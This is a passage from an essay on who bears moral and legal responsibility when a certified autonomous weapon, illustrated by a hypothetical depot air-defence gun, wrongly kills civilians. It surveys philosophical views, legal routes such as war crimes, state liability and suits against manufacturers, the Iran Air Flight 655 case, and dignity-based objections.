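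Even there, critics doubt that the commander escapes responsibility. Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for adults to control but are too young to bear full responsibility. The philosophers Simpson and Müller (2015) use the same comparison against him in *Just War and Robots' Killings*. They point out that Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, is clearly responsible for the killings those children carried out. Likewise, handing a learner driver the car keys and staying at home is negligent. An officer who launches a weapon without knowing what it will do seems negligent in the same way, and the weapon's independence makes the negligence worse.

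This is a good reply when the risk is unreasonable, but it doesn't show who is to blame when a well-tested weapon, used properly, makes a rare mistake.

Sparrow argues convincingly that the machine itself can't be blamed. He says that to blame something, we must be able to imagine punishing it, and that only something that can suffer can be punished. An army could dismantle the depot gun, but that wouldn't punish it. If engineers built a machine that could suffer as people do, we would have to care about its death as we care about a soldier's, and there would be little point in sending it to war in a soldier's place. But a weapon that can't be blamed is a problem only if no person is responsible either.

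### Accepting responsibility in advance

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, suggest a way to assign responsibility even for machines that set their own goals. As a condition of holding office, a general or a president could sign a "blank check", agreeing to take the blame for whatever the machines do. The signer would also get the praise for successes. Consent must be informed and free, and anyone who forced the signer to agree would bear the responsibility instead. Champagne and Tonkens compare this to a ship's captain, who accepts blame for the crew's actions as part of the job. They don't endorse the weapons, and they think the army shouldn't use them if nobody is willing to sign.

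The obvious objection is that accepting blame doesn't make a person blameworthy. If a mother offers to go to prison for a burglary her adult son committed, she is still innocent, even if her consent is free and fully informed. Champagne and Tonkens anticipate the objection that responsibility requires some real link to the act, but they set it aside more than they answer it, replying that we may do without this requirement in automated warfare.

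Their proposal works better for the other kinds of responsibility. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan owes the money if the friend doesn't pay, despite having done nothing wrong. An officer can similarly promise to explain every attack and to see that the victims receive help. The officer may also deserve blame for signing, for example if they hadn't read the test results. But that blame is for recklessness, and the officer would deserve it even if the weapon never hit the wrong target.

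It is also doubtful that anyone can give informed consent to unlimited and unpredictable harm. Under the depot's certificate, however, the minister accepts only a stated risk, which a person can understand and refuse. The commander's consent is more doubtful, since a soldier who refuses to sign may lose a promotion. The army has to protect those who refuse if a signature is to show real consent.

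### Advance control directives

In *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt proposes a way to make a commander's consent better informed. She holds that people are morally responsible only if they decide freely, know the circumstances well enough to foresee the consequences, and are capable of acting on the decision. Someone who has four seconds to react to a jet-powered drone can hardly meet these conditions. Devitt wants commanders to meet them beforehand by preparing an "advance control directive", modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves.

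Before signing, the commander would study the weapon with lawyers, engineers and simulation specialists. The simulation would slow down fast weapons so that the commander could examine each decision, and speed up slow ones, such as an underwater drone on a long patrol, to hold the commander's attention. At the depot, it could stretch the last four seconds of an attack to four minutes so that the commander could see which data led the gun to fire.

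Commanders would also have to learn to reason about probabilities. In one of Devitt's examples, a sensor reports 95 per cent confidence that it has found an enemy truck. That figure may be trustworthy in normal light, but the enemy could have set up cardboard cut-outs of wheels, or fog could make the software classify every vehicle as a truck. A commander would be wrong to read the figure as a 95 per cent chance that the truck is real.

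The directive itself would record nine things:

- the weapon's capabilities and vulnerabilities
- the terrain, weather and team it needs
- the missions it may carry out
- the legal obligations and other rules that apply
- the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk
- who is responsible for which functions, including the manufacturer and subordinates
- safety procedures
- what to do with a damaged weapon
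- which records the weapon must keep for later investigation

Much of this is also in the depot gun's certificate, but the certificate shows that an authority approved the gun for ten depots, whereas a directive would show that the commander of one depot understood the gun and chose to use it there. A directive could also protect the commander. Devitt argues that a commander who received only partial information, selected to suit somebody's agenda, did not decide freely enough to be morally responsible. The blame would then presumably belong to whoever withheld the rest.

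Devitt acknowledges a wealth of evidence that advance care directives in medicine fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change quickly and real situations differ from the ones they imagined. She replies that engineers can limit what a machine does, and that a machine won't change its mind about the agreement. This answers only part of the problem, because the situation around the gun may change even if the gun behaves exactly as the commander expected. A directive therefore needs an expiry date and daily checks, just as the certificate does. Devitt also mentions the danger that such decisions could become box-ticking. A commander who signs a directive every week may stop reading them, and the signature would then be poor evidence of what the commander knew.

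### Blaming the nearest person

An army with all these signatures could still blame the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb blame in a similar way, protecting the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose, which made the aircraft stall. He should have lowered it, but at one point the angle was so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. Whenever he lowered the nose, the reading became valid and the warning started again, as if he had made things worse. American news reports focused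 on the pilots' mistakes. Airbus already knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but had not yet done so on this aircraft.

Autopilot certification helps explain this. Elish points out that an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails to cope, no certified part has failed, so only the pilot can be found at fault. She notes that no certificate covers the interaction between pilot and autopilot.

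The depot gun's certificate could have the same effect. Suppose the gun fires on a friendly aircraft, and investigators find that its error rate is still within the limit. The guard had no other duties and had a few seconds to use the off switch. Investigators might conclude that the gun worked properly and blame the guard. To prevent this, the army should test the gun and the guard together and record which mistakes guards can realistically stop. If 18 out of 20 trained guards fail to stop a particular mistake in trials, it is unfair to blame the next guard who fails to stop it.

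Even if a soldier approves every shot, there may be no one who can fairly be held responsible. Sparrow mentions fighter pilots who have to rely on a computer's judgement of which aircraft are hostile, and asks whether we can blame them if it is wrong. Douer and Meyer used information theory to estimate how much a person contributes to a system's outcomes on average, and found that the share is often low even when the person has a major role. For example, if a guard approves 99 of every 100 shots that a gun recommends, almost every outcome can be predicted from the gun's recommendations, so the guard has little influence on the results despite seeming to make the decisions.

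Operators can still be at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking down. The software had misclassified the pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking was disabled. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. The driver may have deserved some blame, but it was much too early to decide how much.

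Elish contrasts such cases with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software error caused six known overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians operating it couldn't see that anything had gone wrong. The accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault. She suggests that operators are most likely to be blamed right after a highly publicised accident. An army that has suspended the gun's certificate doesn't need to blame anyone that quickly.

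### Many people, each slightly at fault

Even a careful inquiry may find no single culprit. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum used the Therac-25 to illustrate what she called the problem of many hands, in which so many people, including programmers and managers, contribute to a failure that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. At the depot, a tester might have used slightly too few recordings of small jets. An engineer might have mentioned this in an appendix that the head of the authority skimmed, and the commander might have called air traffic control half an hour too early. Each fault is minor, and perhaps none would have caused a death by itself.

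Douer and Meyer describe an earlier model that gives a number for each person's causal responsibility. The number is 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of things that would have to be different for that person's choice alone to decide the outcome.

Suppose five reviewers approve the gun by majority vote. If all five vote yes, a single yes vote becomes decisive only if two others change to no, so *N* is 2 and each reviewer's responsibility is 1/3. If the vote is 3 to 2, each yes vote is already decisive, so *N* is 0 and each of the three has a responsibility of 1. The scores don't have to add up to 1, because several people can each be fully responsible for the same result.

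Another reason to let each group of specialists block the certificate is that each specialist's agreement then becomes decisive, so none of them can claim that the others would have approved the gun anyway. Douer and Meyer consider the model of limited use for designing systems, because it applies to a single known event in the past and ignores probabilities. That matters less for an inquiry, which also examines a single past event. But the model measures whether someone caused the event, not whether they are to blame for it, so a lawyer who approved the gun because the testers supplied false figures would score 1 and could still be blameless.

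Each person should get only as much blame as their own fault deserves, even if the total seems small compared with a death. Someone can still be responsible for the whole. Somebody has to look for minor weaknesses that are dangerous in combination, and at the depot this should be the head of the certifying authority. Skimming the appendix is then a more serious fault for the head than for anyone else, because noticing such combinations is part of the head's job.

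### When everyone kept to the certificate

The hardest case is one where nobody made even a minor mistake. Suppose a civilian is flying alone in a small jet when its navigation fails, and the jet strays into the closed airspace around a depot. The commander made every check that morning, the weather was clear, and the guard was watching. The gun misclassifies the jet as an attack drone and kills the pilot. Investigators find no fault in the gun beyond the residual error that everyone knew about.

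Simpson and Müller compare such deaths to the collapse of a well-built bridge. Engineers design a bridge to withstand floods up to a certain size. If a flood expected once in 300 years destroys it, nobody is to blame, as long as the money for a stronger bridge was better spent elsewhere. Simpson and Müller call the reliability a system ought to have its "tolerance level", and argue that a weapon's tolerance level can allow some mistakes. The pilot had done nothing to lose the right not to be attacked, so the attack "infringed" that right. They would say that it "violated" the right only if the army should not have taken the risk.

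They set two conditions for taking it. The weapon must put civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and the risk must be as low as is technologically feasible. Complying with the certificate doesn't guarantee that either condition is met. If a receiver that picks up civil aircraft's identification signals would have saved the pilot, whoever left it out of the requirements may be to blame, even though everyone at the depot followed those requirements.

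Who bears the risk also matters. Simpson and Müller discuss an example from the philosopher James Lenman in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so 40 are expected to die. One policy halves everyone's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another leaves only 11, by almost eliminating the risk for 19 million people but raising it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million. Those million people can reasonably object that others are safer at their expense.

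The depot gun could have a similar effect. People in the nearby village are safer because fewer drones reach the ammunition, but pilots who pass the depot gain almost nothing and may be in more danger than if a soldier approved every shot. The minister should work out the pilots' risk separately, because a lower total risk is not enough to justify the gun to them. Blanchard and colleagues propose that the people affected help decide how much risk is tolerable, though they admit it is hard to say who those people are when a weapon crosses borders.

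If the gun met both conditions and the minister can justify the risk to pilots as well, I see no one to blame for the death. The minister is still answerable and owes the pilot's family an explanation of why the army took that risk. The state should compensate them. This seems to give the family what Sparrow thought relatives were entitled to, though some critics would reply that no explanation can justify letting a machine take a life.

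Investigators shouldn't accept this conclusion too easily, because residual error is a convenient excuse, and it becomes less plausible as the gun becomes more reliable. Suppose that in any six months there is a 2 per cent chance of a wrongful engagement with nobody at fault, and a 6 per cent chance of one that involves a skipped check or some other fault. If a wrongful engagement happens, the chance that somebody was at fault is about three in four. If engineers halve the residual error and nothing else changes, that chance rises to about six in seven.

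## How the law could assign responsibility for a breach

Even if investigators find someone at fault for a wrongful engagement, a court may be unable to punish anyone or compensate the victims. The five main legal routes are trying the person who used the weapon for a war crime, trying that person's commander, disciplining soldiers within the army, holding the state responsible under international law, and suing the army or the manufacturer for damages. Of these, only military discipline would normally cover a breach of the certificate's conditions if nobody violated the law of armed conflict.

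### War crimes

A crime requires a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind. Massingham and McKenzie explain in *Weapons reviews, autonomous weapons systems, and the international criminal trial* that the International Criminal Court (ICC) has an especially high standard for the state of mind. Prosecutors must generally prove that the accused intended the forbidden result or knew that it was "virtually certain". Recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unreasonable risk, isn't enough.

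A commander who deliberately set the depot gun to fire on air ambulances would meet this standard, but one who switched it on knowing that it makes rare mistakes would not. Under the certificate for ten guns, the chance of at least one wrongful engagement in six months could be as high as 23 per cent, which is a serious risk but far from a certainty.

With 400 guns, the minister could expect about ten wrongful engagements in six months, and the chance of at least one would be above 99.99 per cent. The minister would then be virtually certain that the guns would attack some harmless aircraft, without knowing which. Signing the certificate would probably still not be a war crime, because attacking civilians is one only if somebody directs the attack at them. (A transport minister who approves a motorway also knows that people will die on it.)

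Another war crime, launching an attack knowing that it will cause excessive civilian harm, might fit better. In a study for SIPRI, *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) say that people who develop or use these weapons with that knowledge could be criminally responsible. But it is unclear how a court would compare harm with military advantage when one signature covers thousands of attacks.

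The study also points out that failing to take precautions is not a war crime in itself. A commander who skips the morning call to air traffic control may therefore violate the law of armed conflict without committing an international crime. Some countries' own criminal laws punish negligence, so whether the commander is criminally liable could depend on which country's court hears the case.

### What test records can show

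Massingham and McKenzie suggest that the records of a weapons review can help establish what the accused knew. For a conventional weapon, these records include its range, effects and failure rate. For an autonomous weapon, they should also cover the data used to program or train it, how predictable it is, and any signs that it has learnt by itself. If the army also documents who received this information, investigators can find out what a commander knew before switching the weapon on.

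Suppose trials show that the depot gun fires on 95 out of 100 helicopters of a certain type. The commander signs for the test report and then uses the gun beside a hospital where such helicopters land. The commander would then find it hard to claim ignorance, and prosecutors could argue that the commander was virtually certain the gun would fire on them.

Such a case would be rare, because no authority should certify a gun with those results. The records of a certified gun would normally show that the commander had good reason to expect no mistake, so under the ICC's standard they are more likely to help the defence than the prosecution. Massingham and McKenzie accept that the records could help either side. They are more useful to the prosecution where the standard is lower. If a report showed that the gun fires on 5 per cent of harmless aircraft in rain, using it in rain would be strong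 evidence of negligence, even though 5 per cent is far from virtual certainty.

Commanders might also decide it is legally safer not to read the reports. According to Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), international tribunals have held that commanders aren't liable for carelessly failing to find out about their subordinates' crimes unless they had already received alarming information. The army should therefore require commanders to confirm that they have read the test results, as Devitt's advance control directive would.

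### Command responsibility and discipline

Command responsibility is a commander's criminal liability for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. Human Rights Watch doubts that it can work when the subordinate is a machine. The doctrine requires a crime by the subordinate, and a machine can't commit one because it has no guilty mind. The commander must also have known, or had reason to know, about the crime. Even a commander who has a warning may be unable to stop an attack that lasts a few seconds, and nobody can punish a machine afterwards. The commander must also have effective control over the subordinate, and may lose it if the radio link fails.

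All this is correct, but it matters only if the gun counts as a subordinate. The depot gun is more like a landmine, to which nobody applies command responsibility, than a soldier, so a court should examine the commander's own decision to switch it on. Human Rights Watch answers that this makes no difference, because the commander would still need to have intended a crime. That is fair, but it means the obstacle is the required intent, not the weapon's autonomy.

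Command responsibility still applies to the people around the gun. If a guard changed the settings to shoot down rescue aircraft, a commander who should have known and did nothing could be liable for the guard's crime. Vuletić (2025), in *Accountability in Autonomous Combat*, explains that "should have known" is enough for military commanders under the ICC's statute. A civilian superior is liable only if they were aware of the circumstances and wilfully neglected their duty, so the minister would be harder to convict than the commander.

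Human Rights Watch also points out that when one gun makes an unlawful attack, it is unclear whether only that gun's commander is on notice, or everyone who uses the same software. Until somebody is on notice, the guns could repeat the mistake while nobody has a legal duty to stop them. The model certificate would largely solve this, because the first wrongful engagement suspends automatic fire at all ten depots, and a commander who left a gun in automatic mode after that could not claim ignorance.

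The military can discipline people for a breach even if it causes no war crime or accident. American military law, for example, allows the forces to punish soldiers who neglect a duty they knew about or should have known about. A commander who skipped the call to air traffic control could face punishment even if the gun never fired. This makes discipline the obvious way to enforce a certificate's conditions.

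The main weakness of military discipline is that the army judges itself. Senior officers may protect a colleague, or protect an expensive weapon's reputation by blaming a junior soldier. Discipline also doesn't apply to the manufacturer's engineers or the minister. The certifying authority should therefore investigate accidents itself and publish what it can, even if the army decides on the punishment.

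### The state's responsibility

Under international law, a state is responsible when somebody acting on its behalf breaches one of its obligations, so a claim against the state doesn't depend on finding a guilty individual. Bo and colleagues point out that state responsibility covers every rule of the law of armed conflict, including duties that apply in peacetime, while the weapon is still in development. It therefore suits accidents in which a tester, an engineer and a commander each made a small mistake for the same state. However, it may be difficult to prove which obligation they breached, and when.

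Honest mistakes also make it hard to assign responsibility. The rules on state responsibility don't generally require fault, but the particular obligation may. Suppose the gun fires on a civilian aircraft after everyone has taken every feasible precaution. One lawyer might say that the state breached the rule of distinction by attacking a civilian object, while another might say that a reasonable mistake is not a breach. Bo and colleagues describe this as an existing dispute that unpredictable weapons could make worse.

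Victims usually can't bring such a claim themselves, so their government has to do it for them. An international court can hear the case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. If the victims are citizens of the state that owns the gun, no other government will normally act for them. Suing that state in another country's courts rarely helps, because the International Court of Justice ruled in 2012 that states are immune from such suits even for serious violations.

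### Suing the army or the manufacturer

Human Rights Watch focuses on American courts because the United States is relatively friendly to lawsuits and a leader in the technology. It argues that if victims can't win there, they are unlikely to win elsewhere.

The US government can be sued only if it has agreed to be. It has agreed to many kinds of suits, but not to those over combat activities in wartime, events in a foreign country, or policy decisions, which probably include the choice of weapons. The foreign-country exception once defeated a claim for an engineer who died when an aircraft crashed on take-off from an American base in Canada. Britain is somewhat less strict. Its Supreme Court allowed families of soldiers who had died in Iraq to sue, but not over high-level policy or decisions made in the heat of battle.

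American manufacturers share much of this protection. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled in *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a case about a serviceman's death in a helicopter crash, that a company is not liable for a design defect if the government approved precise specifications, the product followed them, and the company did not deliberately hide a danger the government didn't know about. The Congressional Research Service (2014) explains that the court wanted to avoid undermining the government's immunity for its own decisions.

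*Tort Suits Against Federal Contractors* reports that many courts also protect companies from claims that arise out of combat, although they disagree about how far the protection extends. Jenner & Block's *SCOTUS Denies Cert in Case About Preemption* reports that the government has conceded that appeals courts use different tests, but the Supreme Court declined a chance to settle the matter.

Even without immunity, victims would struggle to prove that the weapon was defective. A court can infer a defect when a car's brakes fail, but a civilian's death doesn't show that a weapon failed, since the law of armed conflict permits some incidental deaths. Human Rights Watch adds that victims would need expensive experts, and that the government might cite secrecy to refuse them access to the software.

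Certification could make these claims either harder or easier. A certificate records that the government approved a particular version of the gun for a particular use, which would help the manufacturer meet the first *Boyle* condition. But it also gives victims a standard to compare the gun with. If investigators show that the gun fires on 1 in 50 harmless aircraft in conditions where the manufacturer promised fewer than 1 in 1,000, victims can much more easily argue that something is wrong with it.

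### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, during a fight with Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, the American cruiser Vincennes crossed into Iranian waters. Minutes later, an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter, according to Judge Reinhardt's summary in a later court case. Captain William Rogers ordered the launch of two missiles, which destroyed the airliner about nine miles away and killed all 290 people on board.

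The first official account contained several errors that made the decision look more reasonable. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 mph outside its usual corridor. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's official investigation found that it had been climbing at 400 to 475 mph and had stayed inside the corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

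The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reports that Fogarty's team suggested the crew might have misread Aegis largely because of stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data". The design of Aegis may also have contributed, since Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced changes to the displays of critical information about approaching targets. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident* adds that congressional auditors had criticised the lack of training for this kind of stress in operational tests of Aegis.

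Carlucci and Crowe said that the crew's mistakes did not result from negligence and that Iran bore heavy responsibility for the deaths. The navy disciplined nobody, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The published file of the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) includes an instruction to withdraw an administrative censure.

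President Reagan sent Iran a note expressing deep regret, but the United States did not formally apologise, according to the encyclopedia entry *Iran Air Flight 655*. Iran took the case to the International Court of Justice. In 1996 the two governments settled, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranian victims' families, without admitting legal liability.

Some of the families also sued in the United States. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), they claimed that the navy had operated the ship negligently and that several companies had designed Aegis badly. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that the exception for combat activities barred the claims against the government, even though Congress had not declared war, and that the companies were immune too. In a separate case, *Nejad v. United States*, the families of four passengers sued the government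 and 12 contractors. With so many suppliers, it would have been hard to show whose equipment, if any, had contributed to the mistake.

### Whether autonomous weapons create a gap

Human Rights Watch concludes that often nobody would be accountable for what autonomous weapons do, and that states should therefore ban them. It argues that accountability should deter future wrongs and give victims the satisfaction of seeing the guilty punished. Its argument concerns weapons without meaningful human control, including those whose supervisor can do very little. The depot gun might well be one of them when a fast drone approaches, because the guard has only seconds to react.

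The Vincennes case is a problem for this argument because people made every important decision, yet no court punished anyone or let the families sue. So part of the gap existed before autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch compares a machine's unlawful attack with a soldier's crime, for which the soldier can at least go to prison. But a gun that misidentifies a helicopter is more like a soldier who makes an honest mistake, which usually isn't a war crime.

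Autonomous weapons could still widen the gap in accountability. When a soldier shoots a civilian, investigators can ask whether it was deliberate, and the threat of prison may deter the next soldier. If machines do more of the shooting, fewer deaths will be traceable to a person whose intentions investigators can examine. Human Rights Watch also warns that armies would struggle to keep these weapons to limited uses once they had them. That risk is a good reason to punish a commander who ignores a certificate's conditions, even when nobody gets hurt.

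Bo and colleagues are more hopeful than Human Rights Watch because they give state responsibility a larger role. They see state responsibility and individual criminal responsibility as complementary, since the first covers any violation by the state's agents and the second covers serious violations by particular people. They acknowledge that states disagree about what the law requires of people who use autonomous weapons, that many people share the work, and that investigators may not understand why the software acted as it did. But a weapon's digital logs could make it easier to trace a violation to particular people.

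They propose that states agree who must do what, and clarify the standards of knowledge, behaviour and care for each person involved. A certificate could do some of this for a particular weapon. If it requires the commander to call the rescue services every morning, investigators don't have to argue about whether a careful commander would have called. But it can't give victims a court to sue in, so it would narrow the gap much more for discipline than for compensation.

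### Making negligence a crime

Vuletić proposes a new international crime, the negligent deployment of autonomous weapon systems. It would apply to commanders, developers and companies whose carelessness caused unlawful harm or a substantial risk of it. Penalties could include prison, fines and bans on working with such weapons. He would prefer to add the crime to the ICC's statute, so that the court could act when a country would not.

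Judges would apply a test with three steps:

1. They would ask what the accused knew about the weapon's limits, or what a reasonable person in the same job would have known.
2. They would examine the precautions, such as tests, human oversight and a way to shut the weapon down.
3. They would check whether the accused monitored the weapon after deployment and responded to signs of trouble.

In Vuletić's example, a commander deploys a drone knowing that it struggles to tell civilians from combatants in certain surroundings. The commander adds no safeguards and does nothing when the drone starts behaving erratically. Someone who had taken all reasonable steps, including thorough testing, would have a defence.

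Vuletić doesn't make it entirely clear whether he would punish negligence or recklessness. Negligence means failing to notice a risk one should have noticed, while recklessness means noticing it and carrying on, and his test switches between the two. He also writes that if a weapon does harm because it can't assess a new situation, courts should look for liability in the programmer who failed to give it that ability. No programmer can prepare for every situation, so this comes close to punishing people for imperfect software. A certificate could make the standard fairer, because an engineer who ran the required trials and reported every failure would have good evidence of reasonable care.

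The biggest obstacle is that the ICC's statute generally requires intent, and Vuletić expects states to resist changing it. He also discusses the worry that fear of prosecution could drive skilled people out of the field. This worry is serious if engineers can't tell what a court will consider careful enough, but much less serious if the crime is limited to hiding test results, skipping required tests or knowingly ignoring a certificate. A country could create this narrower crime without waiting for the ICC.

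After any wrongful engagement, the law could also presume that the supervising commander was negligent unless the commander proves otherwise. This would help victims, who don't have access to the army's records. But in a criminal trial it conflicts with the presumption of innocence, and the ICC's statute forbids shifting the burden of proof to the accused.

The presumption would also often fall on the wrong person. In the previous section's example, somebody was at fault in three out of four wrongful engagements. If the commander, the testers and the engineers were each to blame for a third of those, the commander would be at fault in only one out of four. The presumption would then turn the commander into what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. A fairer rule would presume negligence by the state in a claim for damages, because the state controls the records and a mistaken presumption would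 cost it money instead of sending somebody to prison.

### Deciding who pays

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, has proposed a system of "war torts" in which states would pay for the harm they do to civilians in war, whether or not they acted lawfully. (A tort is a civil wrong for which a victim can claim damages.) Victims would have to prove that a state's forces had harmed them, but not that anyone was at fault.

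Human Rights Watch objects that no-fault compensation isn't the same as accountability, because it wouldn't punish anyone or, in the group's view, deter further harm. This is a good objection to replacing criminal trials with payments, but a state could use both trials and payments.

Payments may also deter harm better than Human Rights Watch suggests. Suppose the army expects its 400 guns to make ten wrongful engagements in six months, and the state must pay $2 million for each. Fitting every gun with a $10,000 receiver that picks up civil aircraft's identification signals would prevent half of these engagements. The receivers would cost $4 million and save $10 million in compensation within six months. If the payment were only $100,000, the receivers would save just $500,000 in that time, and a finance official might prefer to keep paying victims.

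A more practical objection is that few states would accept unlimited financial liability for an entire war. They might accept it for certified autonomous weapons, since the certificate gives the number of wrongful engagements the minister expects. The guns' records would also show which gun fired, and this could otherwise be hard to prove after a battle.

Cummings would put more of the cost on manufacturers by ending their protection from liability for accidents. They know the software best and can often correct it more cheaply than anyone else, so the threat of damages could encourage them to fix it. But a manufacturer doesn't choose where the army puts a gun, or how many missed drones the minister would accept to avoid one wrongful engagement. If the minister chooses the less cautious setting, it seems unfair to make the company pay for the consequences. Companies would probably also raise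 their prices to cover the risk, so the government would end up paying anyway.

It would be better to protect companies from liability for choices the government made with full information, but not for dangers the companies hid. The *Boyle* rule already makes this exception. But a company that hid a danger may still be immune if the accident happened in combat, so Congress would have to limit that immunity too.

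### One helicopter, four accidents

Suppose an American depot gun abroad destroys a medical helicopter and kills the five people on board. The helicopter was flying at 230 km/h, so the gun should have waited for the guard's approval. But its radar measured the speed of the rotor blades and reported 600 km/h, and the gun fired by itself. Nobody wanted to hit the helicopter. The accident could have happened in any of these ways:

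- **Falsified data.** An engineer at the manufacturer knew about the fault and deleted the trials that revealed it. The army and the certifying authority believed the results.
- **Outside the envelope.** The commander moved the gun from its depot to a bridge beside a hospital, where reflections from buildings confused the radar.
- **Untested update.** A maintenance officer installed new software that changed how the radar calculates speed. The officer didn't wait for the tests or tell the commander.
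- **Full compliance.** The trials were honest and everyone kept to the certificate. The helicopter's navigation failed, it strayed into closed airspace, and the radar made a rare error that the trials had not revealed.

The table shows who would probably answer in each case. The last two rows are proposals, and the others describe current law.

| Route | Falsified data | Outside the envelope | Untested update | Full compliance |
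|---|---|---|---|---|
| War crime | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Command responsibility | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Military discipline | Nobody | Commander | Maintenance officer | Nobody |
| State responsibility | The state, if it should have found the fault | The state | The state | Disputed |
| Suit against the manufacturer | Perhaps the manufacturer | Nobody | Perhaps the manufacturer, if it concealed a danger | Nobody |
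| Negligent deployment | Engineer and perhaps the manufacturer | Commander | Maintenance officer | Nobody |
| State liability without fault | The state | The state | The state | The state |

The first two rows would be the same if a soldier had fired by mistake. They could change with the evidence, for example if test records showed that the commander at the bridge knew the gun would almost certainly fire on helicopters.

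The engineer who falsified the data isn't subject to military discipline but could still face an ordinary trial for fraud, and perhaps for the deaths. The victims' families are in a much weaker position, and theirs is the result in the table that is hardest to defend. The manufacturer hid a known danger, so it can't rely on the *Boyle* rule, but a court might still dismiss the families' claim because the gun fired in combat.

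Investigators of the untested update should also look at the commander. If the gun's screen showed version 4.2 and the certificate covered only version 4.1, a commander who compared the numbers each morning would have noticed the mismatch. The model certificate doesn't require this check, so the certifying authority may be partly at fault for leaving it out.

With full compliance, the families would have a right to compensation only if the state were liable without fault. Otherwise they would have to hope for a voluntary payment or a settlement between governments. The settlement over Flight 655 took eight years.

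## Moral objections that testing does not answer

Suppose an army wants to certify a gun for the checkpoint, where it would fire by itself at people carrying weapons. In trials it fires on fewer civilians than soldiers do, and it holds fire when somebody surrenders. The state compensates every victim, and a named person answers for every breach, which deals with Sparrow's complaint that nobody could fairly be held responsible. Many people would still object to the gun, and if any of their objections is sound, the last premise of the argument is false.

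### Whether a machine may kill a person

The philosopher Peter Asaro (2012) argues in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* that tests might show whether a machine can decide whom to kill as well as a person can, but can't show whether it ought to make that decision. He thinks it ought not to, because anyone with the authority to kill has a duty to consider whether the killing is justified. An officer can pass this duty on to a soldier but not to a machine, because a machine can't consider whether a killing is justified.

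In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), the human rights lawyer Christof Heyns bases a similar argument on dignity. He holds that a machine that kills people treats them as objects to destroy, even if it is more accurate than any soldier. Human Rights Watch likewise objects that algorithms reduce people to data points and that a machine cannot understand the value of a life. The objection applies to enemy soldiers as well as civilians, because Heyns doesn't accept that a machine may kill a soldier even where the law allows an army to do so.

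Heyns also thinks it matters that people in war can hope for mercy. In December 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler came across a badly damaged Allied bomber. He could have earned a medal by shooting it down, but he escorted it to safety. A soldier who may lawfully fire can always decide not to, and an autonomous weapon removes that possibility. An army could program its weapons to spare damaged bombers, but only if someone thought of that situation beforehand.

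### Landmines and artillery

Older weapons also kill without understanding what they do. A landmine explodes under a soldier, a farmer or a child, and nobody can plead with it. In an earlier UN report, *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Heyns (2013) counts the lack of human deliberation among the reasons for banning landmines. However, the 1997 ban left anti-vehicle mines lawful, although they understand no more about their victims than other mines do. This suggests that states cared more about which people mines kill than about the lack of human deliberation. Someone who accepts the dignity objection can consistently condemn both kinds of mine.

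Artillery is a harder case for the objection. A crew that shells a wood 20 kilometres away can't see the soldiers in it, and the soldiers can't surrender to an incoming shell. Yet few people conclude that artillery is always wrong. Sharkey (2018) points out that other weapons also compromise dignity, and advises opponents of autonomous weapons not to rely on dignity alone.

Asaro and Heyns could reply that a person has at least decided to attack the soldiers in that wood on that day, while nobody has decided anything about the man who walks up to the checkpoint at noon. Heyns compares this to a mandatory death penalty, where a legislature rules in advance that everyone convicted of a certain crime must die, and no judge may consider the particular case. He also cites a German law that let the defence minister order a hijacked airliner to be shot down. The constitutional court struck down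 the law in 2006, partly because it violated the dignity of the people on board. Heyns thinks the law was wrong partly because the legislature had decided in advance, about a hypothetical case, that a category of people could be killed.

Neither example involves a machine, so the objection seems to be to killing people by category, with nobody left who could make an exception. It would apply equally to a sentry who unthinkingly obeys orders to shoot everyone who crosses a line. Conroy responds to the fear of machines with minds of their own by calling autonomous weapons extensions of human will. That is a good answer to that fear, but the human decision behind the checkpoint gun would be months old and would concern people in general.

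This version of the objection is a serious problem for certification, which moves human judgement to a time when nobody knows who will be killed. How serious it is depends on how much thought we owe each person. Asaro wants every use of lethal force to be an informed decision by a human with the training and time to deliberate. A guard with two seconds to approve a shot would not meet this standard, and neither would many soldiers in ordinary combat. Asaro accepts that we judge people under such pressure more leniently, but he thinks this is no reason to lower the standard when designing a weapon.

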